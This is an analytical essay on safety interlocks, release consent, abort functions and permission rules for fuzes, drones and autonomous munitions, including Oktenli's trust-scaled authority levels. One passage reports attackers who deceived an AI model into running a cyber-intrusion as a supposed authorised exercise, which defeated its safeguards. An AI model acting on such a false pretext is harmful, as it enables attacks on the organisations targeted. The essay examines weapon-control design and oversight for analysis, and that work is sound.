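A fuze keeps a munition safe during storage, handling and launch, arms it once it senses the conditions of actual use, and fires it at the right place or time, as *MIL-HDBK-757, Military Handbook* (1994) explains. The safe-and-arm device controls arming. In a typical artillery shell, a small rotor holds the detonator out of line with the booster, so that if the detonator goes off by accident, it does not set off the booster. Two locks hold the rotor. One opens only under the sustained acceleration of firing, and the other only under the rapid spin that a rifled barrel gives the shell. A shell that falls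 off a truck gets a brief jolt and no such spin, so the rotor stays locked.

Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism and were prone to going off unintentionally, according to Redington (2024), in *Proving Fuze Safety*, a presentation from the US Army's fuze division. Designers in the Second World War began to require two independent physical signs of a launch. The US standard for fuzes is now MIL-STD-1316, whose current edition, Revision F, dates from 2017 and was still valid when the Pentagon issued *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023). Redington gives these maximum failure rates for launched munitions:

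| Phase | Arming too early | Exploding too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

Safe separation is the point at which the weapon is far enough away that its explosion no longer endangers those who launched it. The limits on arming loosen from phase to phase, presumably because people handle a stored shell for years but are near a flying one for only about a second. No limits apply after the last phase. The previous edition, *MIL-STD-1316E*, counts failures only up to safe separation or "the point at which friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection". These limits protect the people who launch the weapon, but they do not restrict how often it may explode beside people who are not its intended target.

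*New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) described the current edition of MIL-STD-1316 five years before it was published, so some details may have changed. The drafters intended the new edition to incorporate the requirements of its NATO counterpart, STANAG 4187. It required at least two independent safety features and allowed a fuze to arm only after sensing physical conditions that occur during or after launch. A software message reporting a launch would not meet this requirement by itself.

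Janow also lists a requirement that designers isolate the control of the safety features from the munition's other processes. Where they cannot, any component or software that helps unlock those features counts as part of the fuze and must meet the fuze standard. A designer who lets an autonomous weapon's target-recognition software unlock one of them would therefore have to qualify that software as fuze software, which is very hard to do for a neural network.

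The locks provide less protection on a loitering munition than on a shell, which lands within a minute or so of their opening. The munition in the earlier example dives 21 minutes after launch, but the physical signs of its launch end within seconds. On the Switchblade, the operator arms the warhead after marking a target. That arming command is the main barrier throughout the search, unless the designer has included a physical lock that stays closed until the command opens it.

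### Power failures and release consent

If an electromagnet holds a firing pin back against a spring, a dead battery lets the spring drive the pin forward and fire the weapon. If the spring holds the pin back and the electromagnet has to push it forward, a dead battery leaves the weapon safe. Designers prefer the second arrangement because damage, cold and age often cut power, while the current needed to fire seldom reaches the electromagnet by accident.

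A short circuit, for example, can cause unintended firing. The US Department of Defense's safety guide for unmanned systems (DoD, 2021), written for programme managers and engineers, therefore recommends keeping the firing power disconnected until as late as possible. Electronic fuzes without a moving barrier need further protection. Janow describes a design with at least three switches between the energy source and the firing circuit. At least one is static, meaning that it is either on or off. At least one other is dynamic and passes energy only while a signal keeps switching it. A transistor that fails permanently on defeats the static switch, but the dynamic one still blocks the current.

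Electronic fuzes can also hold a charge after losing power. *MIL-STD-1316E* required a fuze to drain its firing energy within 30 minutes of a failure or the end of its armed life. According to Janow, the new edition replaces the 30-minute limit with a requirement to drain the energy in as short a time as practical.

Under MIL-STD-1760, the US standard for electrical connections between aircraft and the weapons they carry, a missing voltage also counts as a refusal. The aircraft sends commands to the weapon as digital messages over a data bus, and sends release consent as a steady voltage, nominally 28 volts, on a separate wire. Without that voltage, the weapon must not carry out a safety-critical command, even if the message is correctly formed. A stray "arm" message caused by a software error is therefore harmless by itself, and so is a broken consent wire.

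Release consent is a voltage supplied to the weapon, while separate circuits in the rack drop the bomb. The voltage does not identify who consented. On a crewed aircraft, it usually depends on switches that the pilot operates. On a drone, either a remote operator's command or the mission computer can turn it on. If the same computer writes the message to the weapon and switches the voltage, the two signals agree because they come from the same source.

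### When two interlocks work as one

Suppose two interlocks each fail once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion on which the interlock has to block something. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that a tenth of each interlock's failures come from a shared cause that disables both at once, such as heat, water or a faulty computer. That cause strikes once in 10,000 demands. The other failures, at 0.0009 for each interlock, still coincide only by chance:

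0.0001 + (0.0009 × 0.0009) ≈ 0.0001008

If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the combined failure rate is about one in 10,000, roughly a hundred times the rate for independent interlocks. Nearly all of that rate comes from the shared cause, so a third interlock exposed to it would barely help. Even if only one failure in 1,000 had a shared cause, the combined rate would be about two in a million, double the independent rate. Across 100,000 munitions that each face one such demand, the independent design would produce 0.1 failures on average, compared with about ten if a tenth of failures had a shared cause.

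DoD's guide recommends several defences against failures that share a cause. Firing should require at least two different messages in the right order, each sent by a separate action of whoever controls the weapon. Safety data should be stored in more than one area of memory, and the software should compare the copies before using them. In one of the guide's examples, a ground vehicle's stability checks run on a different processor from its autonomous navigation.

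Engineers combine these rates in a fault tree, a diagram of every combination of faults that could cause an accident. They rely on this calculation because no test programme could fire enough fuzes to confirm a rate of one in a million directly. Under Army guidance that Redington cites, designers assign software and microprocessor logic a failure probability of around 100 per cent. They can then leave the program's inner workings out of the analysis, provided that hardware still blocks the accident. A targeting program could therefore be wrong every time without raising the calculated chance of an explosion before launch, because the mechanical locks alone keep that chance below one in a million.

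Interlocks also make weapons less reliable. If each of two locks wrongly stays closed on one real launch in 100, about 2 per cent of the weapons fail to arm. If a ship has time to fire only one interceptor at an incoming missile, that failure may be as deadly as an accidental explosion. Fault trees of this kind omit failures to arm because they cover only unintended arming and explosions.

### How MIL-STD-882 grades software

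Fuze designers can assume that software fails because hardware stands behind it. Elsewhere in a weapon there may be nothing behind the software, and someone has to decide how thoroughly to check it. MIL-STD-882E (2012), the Pentagon's general standard for system safety, does not base that decision on how often the software fails, since engineers can seldom estimate this from past data. It combines the severity of the possible accident with the software's control over the hazard. The result is a grade from 1, the most demanding, to 5. These are the grades when the accident could kill someone:

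| Control category | What the software does | Grade | Checks required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls the hazard with no chance for anyone or anything to intervene in time | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls the hazard but leaves time for an independent safeguard or a person to intervene | 1 | The same |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, with independent backups | 2 | The same, without the code analysis |
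| Influential | Supplies information that an operator uses to decide | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
| No safety impact | Has no control over the hazard | 5 | None |

Grade 4, which requires only safety tests, applies to some less severe accidents.

"Autonomous" means something different here than in Directive 3000.09. A simple timer that fires a charge would count as autonomous if nobody could stop it, even though it selects no target. The line between the first two categories is close to a test of reversibility, because it depends on whether something can still prevent the harm. But when a death is possible, both categories get grade 1, so the developer must still analyse the code even if there is an abort button.

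The standard also uses the words "reversible" and "irreversible", but only for environmental damage. Irreversible significant damage is in the highest severity class, along with death, and reversible significant damage is one class lower.

The "influential" category is the weak point for weapons because a program that marks a vehicle as hostile and leaves the decision to an operator may fall into it and escape analysis of its code. If the operator has six seconds and no other source of information, the program has in practice made much of the decision. DoD also expects that current analysis methods will probably become insufficient as autonomous software grows larger and more complex. A safety team that could not complete the analysis might be unable to certify the software.

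### What the Pentagon's guide asks after loss of command

The 2021 guide contains 36 recommendations, called precepts. A programme can depart from them if it records its reasons and the responsible official accepts the risk. If a link fails or carries corrupted data, DoD recommends that the system go into a predetermined state that is safe, or at least of acceptable risk, while it tries to reconnect. The system should make this change once an unexpected silence has lasted a set time, and the control station should alert the operator immediately. The system should also distinguish an unexpected loss of contact from a planned one, such as radio silence.

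The guide is more specific about weapons. It repeats the lost-link clause that the Pentagon later dropped from Directive 3000.09. Under that clause, a weapon that loses contact with its operator may attack only targets that an operator has already selected. The guide adds that these approvals should expire after a time suited to the mission. This would help with the truck that drives from an ammunition depot to a clinic, if the approval expired before the truck arrived.

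The weakness is that the guide defines "safe state" in two ways. Its glossary defines it as a state in which a system "can perform no harm to humans, or other entities". The main text defines it as a state of acceptable risk for the current operation, and counts "weapons armed" as safe during an engagement, "except to the enemy". Under the second definition, a munition diving at its target is already in a safe state, so it could follow an instruction to enter a safe state by continuing the attack.

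In one of the guide's examples, a drone has orders to return to base if it loses its link. The link drops just after the drone receives a command to fire, while its weapons have power. If communications return, DoD wants the drone and its weapons to "default to the planned or expected state". The example does not settle whether the drone should fire while the link is down. Elsewhere the guide suggests limiting how long safety-critical commands stay valid. With a two-second limit, for example, the fire command would expire before the drone had turned for home.

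A predetermined state can also be a poor choice. In another example, an uncrewed boat with a snapped steering cable went into its preset safe state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. Reconnection has its own dangers. The guide's 2007 predecessor, also from DoD, warns that a controller must confirm it has regained contact with the intended vehicle. That document compares its 30 precepts with more than 115 policy documents and standards, and identifies 12 that no Pentagon or service policy addressed. These include treating an unmanned system as unsafe until someone verifies otherwise, and loading or powering its weapons as late as possible.

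### Keeping weapons apart from learning systems

A learning system's behaviour can change after testing. One remedy is to keep the weapon's firing controls physically separate from the system, so that no change in its software can fire the weapon. The DoD guide comes close to this. It says that AI cannot control the systems that fire or release weapons, and that the controls for engaging and firing should be separate from those for searching and identifying. Behaviour learned in the field must not affect safety functions until someone has validated it.

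Software that defends a weapon against hackers shows why separation is useful. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), written for a NATO research group, describes a learning program that would run on the computers of a vehicle, ship or drone and destroy enemy malware there. It may delete or quarantine software, but only on its own computer and under rules of engagement. Kott and colleagues accept that it could disable important friendly software by mistake, and that jamming will often prevent a remote controller from overriding it. If the program shared a computer with the check that blocks weapon release, it might delete the check, but it could not reach a mechanical lock or a separate processor.

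Physical separation works less well when the learning system only supplies information. Suppose a neural network labels a vehicle as a tank and ordinary code then sends the fire command. The network has no connection to the trigger, yet its label determines whether the weapon fires. Separation protects against a signal that bypasses the firing procedure, but not when the procedure runs correctly on a wrong label.

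The guide's wording on who may send the firing messages does not rule this out. DoD writes that, for the arm and fire commands, "both messages should not originate within the UxS [unmanned system] launching platform". That could mean that neither message may come from the platform, or only that at least one must come from outside it. Either way, a drone with no link could not send both alone. But the guide also allows a human commander to put software in control of the weapon, and that software may consent to firing under criteria that an operator has set or checked. It gives launch as an example of an event that can count as authorization to fire. A person could then take part only once, at launch, while software outside the drone sends both messages.

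### Wave-off, diversion and self-destruction after release

Release interlocks can no longer prevent harm once a weapon has left its launcher. Preventing harm then requires an action, such as turning the weapon away, which depends on power, working controls and usually a communications link. A dead battery can therefore stop a munition in flight from turning away, even though the same failure would keep a bomb safe on its rack.

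DoD's guide recommends an abort function that puts the system into a safe state, and says operators should be able to abort a mission where this is "appropriate and feasible". The function should be separate from the AI software and able to override it, and may need its own communication path so that one fault does not disable both. To prevent accidental use, one of the guide's examples requires two actions in a fixed order to work the abort switch. If the second action takes one second, it would reduce the operator's usable time in the earlier example of a 12-second dive from six seconds to five.

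A wave-off cancels the attack and keeps the munition flying, which preserves the most options. When the munition cannot climb away, the operator may still be able to divert it. The US Navy's Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile can receive a new target in flight by satellite. With a laser-guided bomb, the operator can move the laser spot to empty ground, and the bomb follows as far as its speed and height allow.

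The distance a weapon can be diverted shrinks quickly as it nears impact. A weapon that can accelerate sideways at *a* metres per second squared for *t* seconds can move its impact point by about ½*at*² metres. A hypothetical glide bomb with a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared could move it 250 metres in ten seconds, about 63 metres in five seconds and 10 metres in two seconds. Ten metres would rarely protect anyone from a large warhead. Diversion also needs a place to send the weapon. DoD suggests that planners choose alternative recovery points along the route, including some zones for self-destruction, and that operators be able to change them during the mission. A munition without a link can use only its stored points, and people may have moved into one of them since it was stored.

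Self-destruction is the least reversible of the three because it replaces one danger with a smaller one. Fragments fall on whatever is below, and if the charge only breaks up the munition, live explosive may fall too. DoD wants self-destruction to avoid damaging other friendly systems and leave no unexploded ordnance, and it wants the system to alert the operator first. That warning is sensible while the link works, but the designer has to decide in advance whether the munition should destroy itself without warning the operator if the link fails.

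Disarming the fuze in flight prevents the explosion but not the impact. An electronic fuze can disarm by draining its firing charge, but many mechanical fuzes cannot disarm because their rotors lock in place once they have turned.

### Deliberate commands that pass every lock

A fuze uses acceleration and spin to detect a real launch, because accidents rarely produce both. It has no comparable physical sign that an attack is justified. If an operator or a program misidentifies a bus as an armoured vehicle and orders a strike, the messages still arrive in the right order, release consent is present, the launch is real and every lock opens as designed.

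Parts of the wider safety system address wrong targets. DoD lists firing on unintended targets among its example accidents, and describes a case in which whoever controls the weapon asks to fire on friendly troops, but a human commander recognises them and refuses. That safeguard works only if the commander has better information and enough time. The guide also defines an accident as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. An attack on the intended building may therefore count as an accident if it kills far more civilians than the commander expected, but not if the commander expected those deaths and wrongly judged them acceptable.

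In missile defence, the wrong decision can be to hold fire. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, considers AI aids that help crews respond to incoming missiles. If two aids disagree, the system may choose the wrong action and let a missile through. Faulty or outdated training data could make an aid ineffective, and a crew may ignore a correct recommendation that it distrusts. A fuze cannot correct any of these errors. If nobody launches the interceptor, its locks stay closed, as MIL-STD-1316 requires.

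## How software and mission settings divide the two kinds of action

Fuzes and firing circuits cannot distinguish a bus from an armoured vehicle, so limits on what an autonomous weapon attacks must come from its orders, its software or the settings a crew loads before the mission. Air-defence crews have used such settings for decades. They specify how well a target must be identified, where and when a weapon may operate, and what it does after losing contact. Newer proposals add rules for withdrawing and restoring permissions during the mission, when enemy jamming can have the most effect.

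### Weapons control status and ship engagement rules

Commanders of air-defence units in NATO forces set one of three weapons control statuses. The status determines how well crews must identify an aircraft before they fire.

| Status | Crews may fire at | If nobody has identified the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything they have not identified as friendly | They may fire |
| Weapons tight | Only what they have identified as hostile | They must wait |
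| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a direct order | They must wait unless it attacks them |

The status changes what a crew must establish before firing, but an interceptor's hit is irreversible under all three. A commander with many friendly aircraft overhead will usually prefer "tight", and one who expects only enemy missiles may choose "free". Even under "hold", a crew that wrongly believes it is under attack may still fire.

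The crew of a ship with the Aegis system can load engagement rules, which sailors call doctrine statements, into the software. Each statement describes a radar track by features such as speed, height, range and response to identification signals, and specifies what the system should do about it. In semi-automatic mode, a person still orders the launch. In the most automatic mode, Auto-Special, the system launches at any track that fits the description unless someone stops it.

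A hypothetical statement might cover any track that does not identify itself as friendly, flies below 100 metres, exceeds 250 metres per second and comes within 25 kilometres while heading for the ship. The missile in the earlier example, at 24 kilometres and 300 metres per second, meets these conditions. A friendly fighter returning low and fast with a broken transponder, the radio that answers identification signals, also meets them. The crew has approved the conditions, and the software attacks any track that meets them. A Patriot battery made a comparable mistake in 2003 when it shot down a British Tornado. Adding conditions spares more friendly aircraft but makes the rule easier for an attacker to evade, for instance by flying at 240 metres per second.

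In the general arrangement that The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* describes, a commander delegates control to a machine task by task but keeps command. A ship's captain who switches on Auto-Special delegates one task. The captain remains answerable for the result, but exercised most of the judgment when the crew wrote the statement.

### Area, time and lost-link settings

Planners can also confine a weapon to an area and a period. An area limit depends on navigation. If a munition searching a square with sides of 2 kilometres loses its satellite signal, it may fall back on motion sensors whose position error grows by half a metre per second. After twelve minutes, it could be 360 metres from its calculated position. To be sure of staying inside the square, the software has to exclude the outer 360 metres on every side, which leaves a square with sides of 1,280 metres, or 41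 per cent of the original area. Software that keeps the original boundary would let the munition attack up to 360 metres outside it. A time limit is more reliable, because an onboard clock works without a satellite signal or a communications link.

A lost-link profile lists the steps an uncrewed aircraft follows after a set period without contact. Planners commonly have it climb to regain contact, fly a stored route to a safe point, circle there, and then land or come down at a chosen site. The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper has to command each weapon release, so a lost link prevents this irreversible act without any special rule. An autonomous munition finds targets with onboard software, so its profile has to state whether it may still attack after losing the link. The profile should also state what happens when the link returns. Armed forces publish few of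 these profiles, so outsiders can seldom check whether they cover either point.

Allies load different settings into their autonomous systems. In February 2026 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States tested about thirty such systems in one exercise, which included a live strike by a one-way attack munition. Earlier exercises in the series had shown that the three navies could control one another's systems. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), an article by Oktenli, warns that one ally's machines might attack a contact while another's hold fire. He proposes a common, tested procedure for halting any system in a combined force, whichever country owns it. He also wants allies to publish profiles that set out what their systems may attack, what triggers human review and how to recall a pending action. The halt procedure seems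 useful. Publishing the profiles is riskier, because Oktenli fears that adversaries will calibrate provocations to each ally's thresholds, and public profiles would reveal those thresholds without any need for probing. Sharing the profiles only among allies would avoid most of that risk.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Some fighter aircraft, including the F-35, already carry software that overrides the pilot for a few seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's path with the terrain ahead. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, perhaps because the pilot has passed out, the software pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot. This is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor takes over from a complex controller just before the controller breaks a safety limit. Auto GCAS had saved 13 lives and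 12 aircraft by June 2023, according to *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023), an article from the US Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system.

The software has to find the point of no return and act just before it. A fighter in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second. If it can curve upwards at 40 metres per second squared, its path follows a circle with this radius:

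r = v² / a = 200² / 40 = 1,000 metres

The aircraft then loses another 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 134 metres, before it levels out, so the pull-up must start at least that far above the ground, plus a margin for error. Starting two seconds earlier, at 334 metres, would be safer in an emergency but would interrupt pilots who fly low on purpose. Castrejon describes a low-level test flight through West Virginia in 2019 that checked for such false alarms.

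Auto GCAS has protective authority to take a reversible action. If the software is wrong, the pilot loses a few seconds and some surprise. Its decision is also simple, because the ground stays where the map shows it and pulling up is nearly always safe. Whether a truck is a lawful target depends on facts that an altimeter cannot measure, and a ship under missile attack has no action as safe as pulling up. A munition's software could still use the same approach to timing by calculating the last moment at which the munition can climb away, checking then whether the approval is still valid, and breaking off if it is not.

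Kerianne Hobbs, who leads the laboratory's work on safe autonomy, distinguishes systems that switch to a backup controller, such as Auto GCAS, from newer ones that change a command only as much as needed to keep it within several limits. The newer method suits steering, where a slightly gentler turn may be enough. A weapon cannot be partly released, so a monitor can only permit or block the release.

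At Edwards Air Force Base in California, engineers use runtime assurance to fly experimental AI on two test aircraft. They set speed and other limits tighter than the aircraft's real ones, and a human pilot takes over if the AI exceeds them. Mark Mote, who wrote a survey of the field with Hobbs, points out that the monitor works without any information about the software it guards. But a jammed munition has no pilot to take over. Hobbs also counts combining several monitors among the biggest remaining challenges. For example, one monitor might command a climb to avoid a hill while another commands a descent to avoid an aircraft.

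### Oktenli's rules for granting and withdrawing permission

Oktenli proposes putting a monitor of this kind between an AI model and everything it can do, including firing. *Burak Oktenli*, a profile on the Australian Army's education site The Cove, confirms that he is an independent researcher. There is no public sign that any armed force has fielded his designs, but they deserve attention because they state in unusual detail when a permission should end and when it should return.

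Oktenli's June 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute starts from a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers tricked an AI model into treating the operation as an authorised defensive exercise, and it carried out most of an intrusion against roughly thirty organisations. The model's built-in safeguards failed because they relied on the same false premise. Oktenli concludes that a separate mechanism should decide whether an action may go ahead, ideally one anchored in hardware that the model does not control. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) likewise bars model output from directly triggering a strike. It adds that staff should be able to reject the output without disrupting their other work, and to see which model, data and rules shaped it. An outside check is much harder than a model to mislead with a false story, but a decoy that fools the model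 will also fool the check if both rely on the same camera.

Oktenli sets a maximum time for the pause before high-stakes actions, after which the system aborts the action if nobody has approved it. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, instead proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Used together, the rules would give a person time to think and prevent an unanswered request from becoming a strike. Both work poorly against a mass attack. At five seconds each, the officer on the ship in the earlier example could review only twelve missiles, and a default of inaction would let the thirteenth through.

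If authority were scaled to the stakes, the system would respond to each request by acting, handing the decision to a human, holding or aborting. It would shift control towards the human whenever trust in its inputs fell or its proposed action did not match its assessment of the situation.

Twelve years earlier, Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed a similar scheme, in which a switch sorts each possible attack as allowed, open to a human operator or forbidden. The weapon would generate a new time-stamped key every time it sensed a target, and if one key triggered two conflicting rules, the switch would cancel both and wait for another key. This is a sensible way to handle contradictions, but the switch restricts attacks only as much as its rules do, and one of those rules lets the weapon attack a target whose hostility it has learned by observation.

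In his August essay for the Modern War Institute, he argues that a weapon should lose a permission at once and regain it slowly after jamming. Fresh input from an operator can count towards regaining it, but one clean video frame should not cancel out thirty seconds of corrupted evidence. Without such a rule, a reading that hovers near the threshold makes the weapon repeatedly gain and lose the right to act, which he calls permission flapping. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, setting a stricter threshold for regaining a permission than for keeping it. He does not propose the same delay for every weapon, because a short-range defence under mass attack cannot wait as long as a munition circling near civilians.

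He also ties each approval to the evidence behind it. If the sensor frame, target track, navigation solution, model version or policy setting changes before the weapon acts, the approval should not automatically carry over. Applied literally, this rule would make approval useless, because a camera produces a new frame many times a second and the picture changes throughout a dive. Designers would have to specify how much change is allowed before an approval lapses, and those limits would affect the outcome of more attacks than the rule itself. For example, they might let an approval stand if the vehicle has moved 20 metres along the same road, but not if the track broke for two seconds beside another vehicle.

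### The four levels from A3 to A0

In Oktenli's *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, an abstract addressed to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, these ideas become a formula:

A = A_base × G(τ) × D(Δτ) × τ

The score τ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the system can trust its sensors. A_base is the starting authority, G is a gate that depends on trust, and D is a damping factor that depends on how trust is changing. The result, A, sets how much the machine may do. A related technical report, *HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture* (2026), uses four inputs, which are the operator's quality, confidence in the context, the threat in the environment and sensor trust.

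Multiplying invented values of 0.9 for the base, 1 for an open gate, 0.8 for damping after a sudden drop and 0.7 for trust gives an authority of about 0.50. If the gate closes to 0, authority is 0 whatever the other values are, so a good operator or a calm environment cannot make up for failed sensors.

The trust score comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence in which a source can leave part of its belief unassigned. Suppose a satellite receiver assigns 0.8 to "position correct" and leaves 0.2 unassigned, while a camera that compares landmarks assigns 0.7 to "position wrong" and leaves 0.3 unassigned. Their conflict is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The standard rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives about 0.55 for "correct" and 0.32 for "wrong", so a spoofed position would still look more likely right than wrong. Yager's rule, a variant, moves the conflict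 into "unknown" and gives 0.24 for "correct", 0.14 for "wrong" and 0.62 for "unknown". *BLADE-CUAS Governance Node*, Oktenli's design for a counter-drone station with no weapon or jammer attached, uses Yager's rule and treats high conflict as a sign of deception. This method can't detect deception that fools both sensors in the same way, because their readings then agree.

These levels govern a small rover that costs under $500. The DARPA abstract and Oktenli's *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* describe the levels as follows.

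| Level | Speed limit | What the rover may do |
|---|---|---|
| A3, full autonomy | 100 per cent | Navigate, plan and carry out its mission without an operator |
| A2, constrained | 50 per cent | Follow cautious routes, with an alert to the operator |
| A1, limited | 25 per cent | Hold or return to base; anything more needs an operator's supervision |
| A0, safe mode | Motors off | Wait for an operator's recovery command or a physical reset |

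The rover drops a level when its trust score falls below 0.6 and moves back up only when the score exceeds 0.8. Suppose the score, read once a second, runs 0.85, 0.58, 0.63, 0.57, 0.66, 0.72, 0.83. With a single threshold of 0.6, the rover would lose and regain its permission twice within the first five readings. The two thresholds make it lose the permission at the second reading and prevent it from regaining it before the seventh. A dwell timer adds a further delay by requiring the rover to spend a minimum time at each level before it moves up. A separate microcontroller drives the motors and checks each command, so the main computer cannot move the rover by itself.

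One of the rover's rules allows at most two changes of level in any ten seconds, which could conflict with immediate contraction. If trust collapses and the rover steps down one level at a time from A3, it reaches A1 after two changes and has to wait before dropping to A0. Limiting only upward changes would avoid this.

The levels do not transfer easily to weapons. Switching off a rover's motors is harmless unless it has stopped on a road, but a quadcopter without motors falls, and a fixed-wing munition glides to the ground with its warhead. The speed limits cause problems even before the motors are switched off. At the same wing angle, lift varies with the square of speed, so an aircraft has a quarter of the lift at half speed and a sixteenth at quarter speed. Most fixed-wing munitions would stall at A1, the level meant to bring them home. Oktenli (2026), in *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy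 for Contested Environments*, keeps four levels for an aircraft and adds a recovery module, but has tested that version only in a browser simulation. An aircraft needs a lowest level at which it keeps flying or makes a controlled landing, with weapon release blocked separately.

The four levels limit movement, which is mostly reversible. None specifies whether the system may release a weapon, so somebody would still have to decide which levels allow a strike. A single trust score also conflicts with the August essay, where Oktenli wants a system to lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed. For example, a munition whose satellite receiver has failed but whose camera works perfectly should stop relying on its coordinates but can keep tracking a truck, and a single score would restrict both.

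The design remains at an early stage. Oktenli's technical report uses five tiers, but his description of the rover mentions both four levels and six. The DARPA abstract calls the rover operational, whereas the description lists its assembly, software and physical tests as unfinished. He has so far evaluated the rules mainly in simulation. The abstract also claims that current practice is either fully autonomous or fully manual. This overlooks the three weapons control statuses, the modes of Aegis and the scale in RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*, which runs from level 0, full pilot authority, to level 5, full autonomy. People change the level on those scales, and Oktenli adds a scale whose level changes automatically as the sensors become more or less trustworthy.

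### Settings for the loitering munition

Applied action by action, his principles could produce the following settings for the loitering munition in the earlier example. The figures are invented.

| Action | Required evidence | Fallback | Recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly and hold position | Working motion sensors; position error under 500 metres | Head for a stored safe area | Position error back under 300 metres for 5 seconds |
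| Search and track | Clear image; munition certainly inside its area | Stop searching and circle | Resume at once |
| Start the dive | Working link; two position sources that agree; approval for this track, no more than 15 seconds old | Keep tracking; cancel the approval | Link and position good for 10 seconds without a break, then a new approval |
| Continue the dive | Working link and an unbroken track, until 3 seconds before impact | Pull up | New approach and new approval |
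| Break off | One authenticated command, or the loss of any condition for the dive | None needed | Not applicable |

The recovery rules become stricter as the actions become harder to undo. Resuming a search too early wastes a little battery charge, so one good image is enough, but starting a dive requires more evidence because doing it too early may kill someone. Breaking off needs the least evidence, although the command must carry a code proving who sent it, or an enemy could call off attacks with forged messages.

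A changed timeline shows what the recovery rule does. The operator now approves the attack at 20:50, and the munition needs five seconds to line up. The enemy then switches a jammer on and off. The middle column shows software that restores a permission as soon as its conditions return and continues against a selected target if the link fails during the dive. The right-hand column follows the settings above.

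| Time | Event | Immediate recovery | Slow recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:50 | The operator approves | Permission to dive | Permission to dive |
| 20:52 | The jammer cuts the link and satellite signal | Permission withdrawn, approval kept | Permission withdrawn, approval cancelled |
| 20:56 | Both return | Permission restored; the dive begins | The 10-second count begins |
| 20:58 | Both fail again | The dive continues without a link | The count returns to zero; tracking continues |
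| 21:08 | Jamming continues | Impact | Tracking continues |
| 21:20 | Both return for good | – | The count begins again |
| 21:30 | Ten good seconds have passed | – | The operator may approve a new attack |

With immediate recovery, the timing of the enemy's jamming in effect determined when the attack happened. The link came back for two seconds, but the operator needs three to recognise a problem, press the button and have the command take effect, so nobody could have stopped the dive. The last picture the operator had time to act on was from before 20:52.

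With slow recovery, the munition can still use the two seconds to send its latest images and position, and it would obey a command to break off or fly home. But during the 34-second delay from 20:56 to 21:30, a truck moving at 10 metres per second covers 340 metres, which may be enough to reach a tunnel or a crowded street.

### Whether jamming creates a sanctuary

Oktenli raises the objection that an enemy could jam continuously and create a sanctuary where nothing can strike. He replies that full permission would not defeat the jammer and would only let the munition act on evidence that is still poor. He also wants designers to decide in advance what the munition may still do, such as keep its track, relay data or return.

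These reversible actions are useful even when the munition is jammed. A munition that keeps following a convoy can attack once the convoy leaves the jammed area, if its battery lasts, and one that flies out of the jammer's range can report what it has seen. Relaying data helps less, since the jammer may be blocking the link. The munition still cannot strike the convoy inside the jammed area, so these actions matter less to soldiers under fire from the vehicles it is following.

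Slow recovery can also let an enemy maintain the sanctuary with less jamming. Oktenli notes that intermittent jamming can cost less and be harder to locate than continuous jamming, and therefore argues against restoring permissions after one good reading. But if the munition needs ten unbroken good seconds, an enemy who jams for one second in every ten can block it indefinitely. Under immediate recovery, the same pulses would leave the munition free to attack 90 per cent of the time. A rule that required nine good seconds out of any ten would defeat that pattern, and the enemy would have to jam for twice as long. Designers would be choosing between the risk that an enemy can trigger attacks and the risk that an enemy can prevent them, and near civilians the second is usually the better one to accept.

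The August essay answers the objection more strongly but gives up part of the principle. Oktenli would let a jammed munition attack some classes of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, and would require fresh confirmation from outside for others. Jamming would then not protect targets in the permitted classes, but the munition could carry out an irreversible act while nobody can reach it.

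### Approval that continues without a link

Devitt's advance control directives make this exception the basis of the design. Devitt models them on medicine's advance care directives, which record what treatment patients want if they later cannot decide. A commander would likewise decide in advance, with expert advice and without time pressure, what a weapon may do when events move too fast for anyone to follow. The directives would also cover missions so slow that nobody could stay alert, such as weeks of underwater surveillance.

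Before giving this approval, commanders would work with the system during development and in simulations, exercises and trials until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets. Simulations would slow down fast engagements so that commanders could examine each decision, and speed up slow patrols so that rare events came closer together. Swarms would first run through many risky scenarios, and the results would help shape guidance for their use. Devitt proposes a method but leaves the legal requirements and operational limits of each directive to those who write it.

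A directive might permit the munition to attack any air-defence radar vehicle inside the search area before 27:00, with or without a link, if the camera and a receiver tuned to radar signals both identify it. If the target in the jamming episode were such a vehicle, the munition would attack on time and the jamming would have little effect. A transmitting radar is also unusually easy to recognise. A directive for "trucks carrying ammunition" would be much weaker, because neither sensor can detect what is inside a truck.

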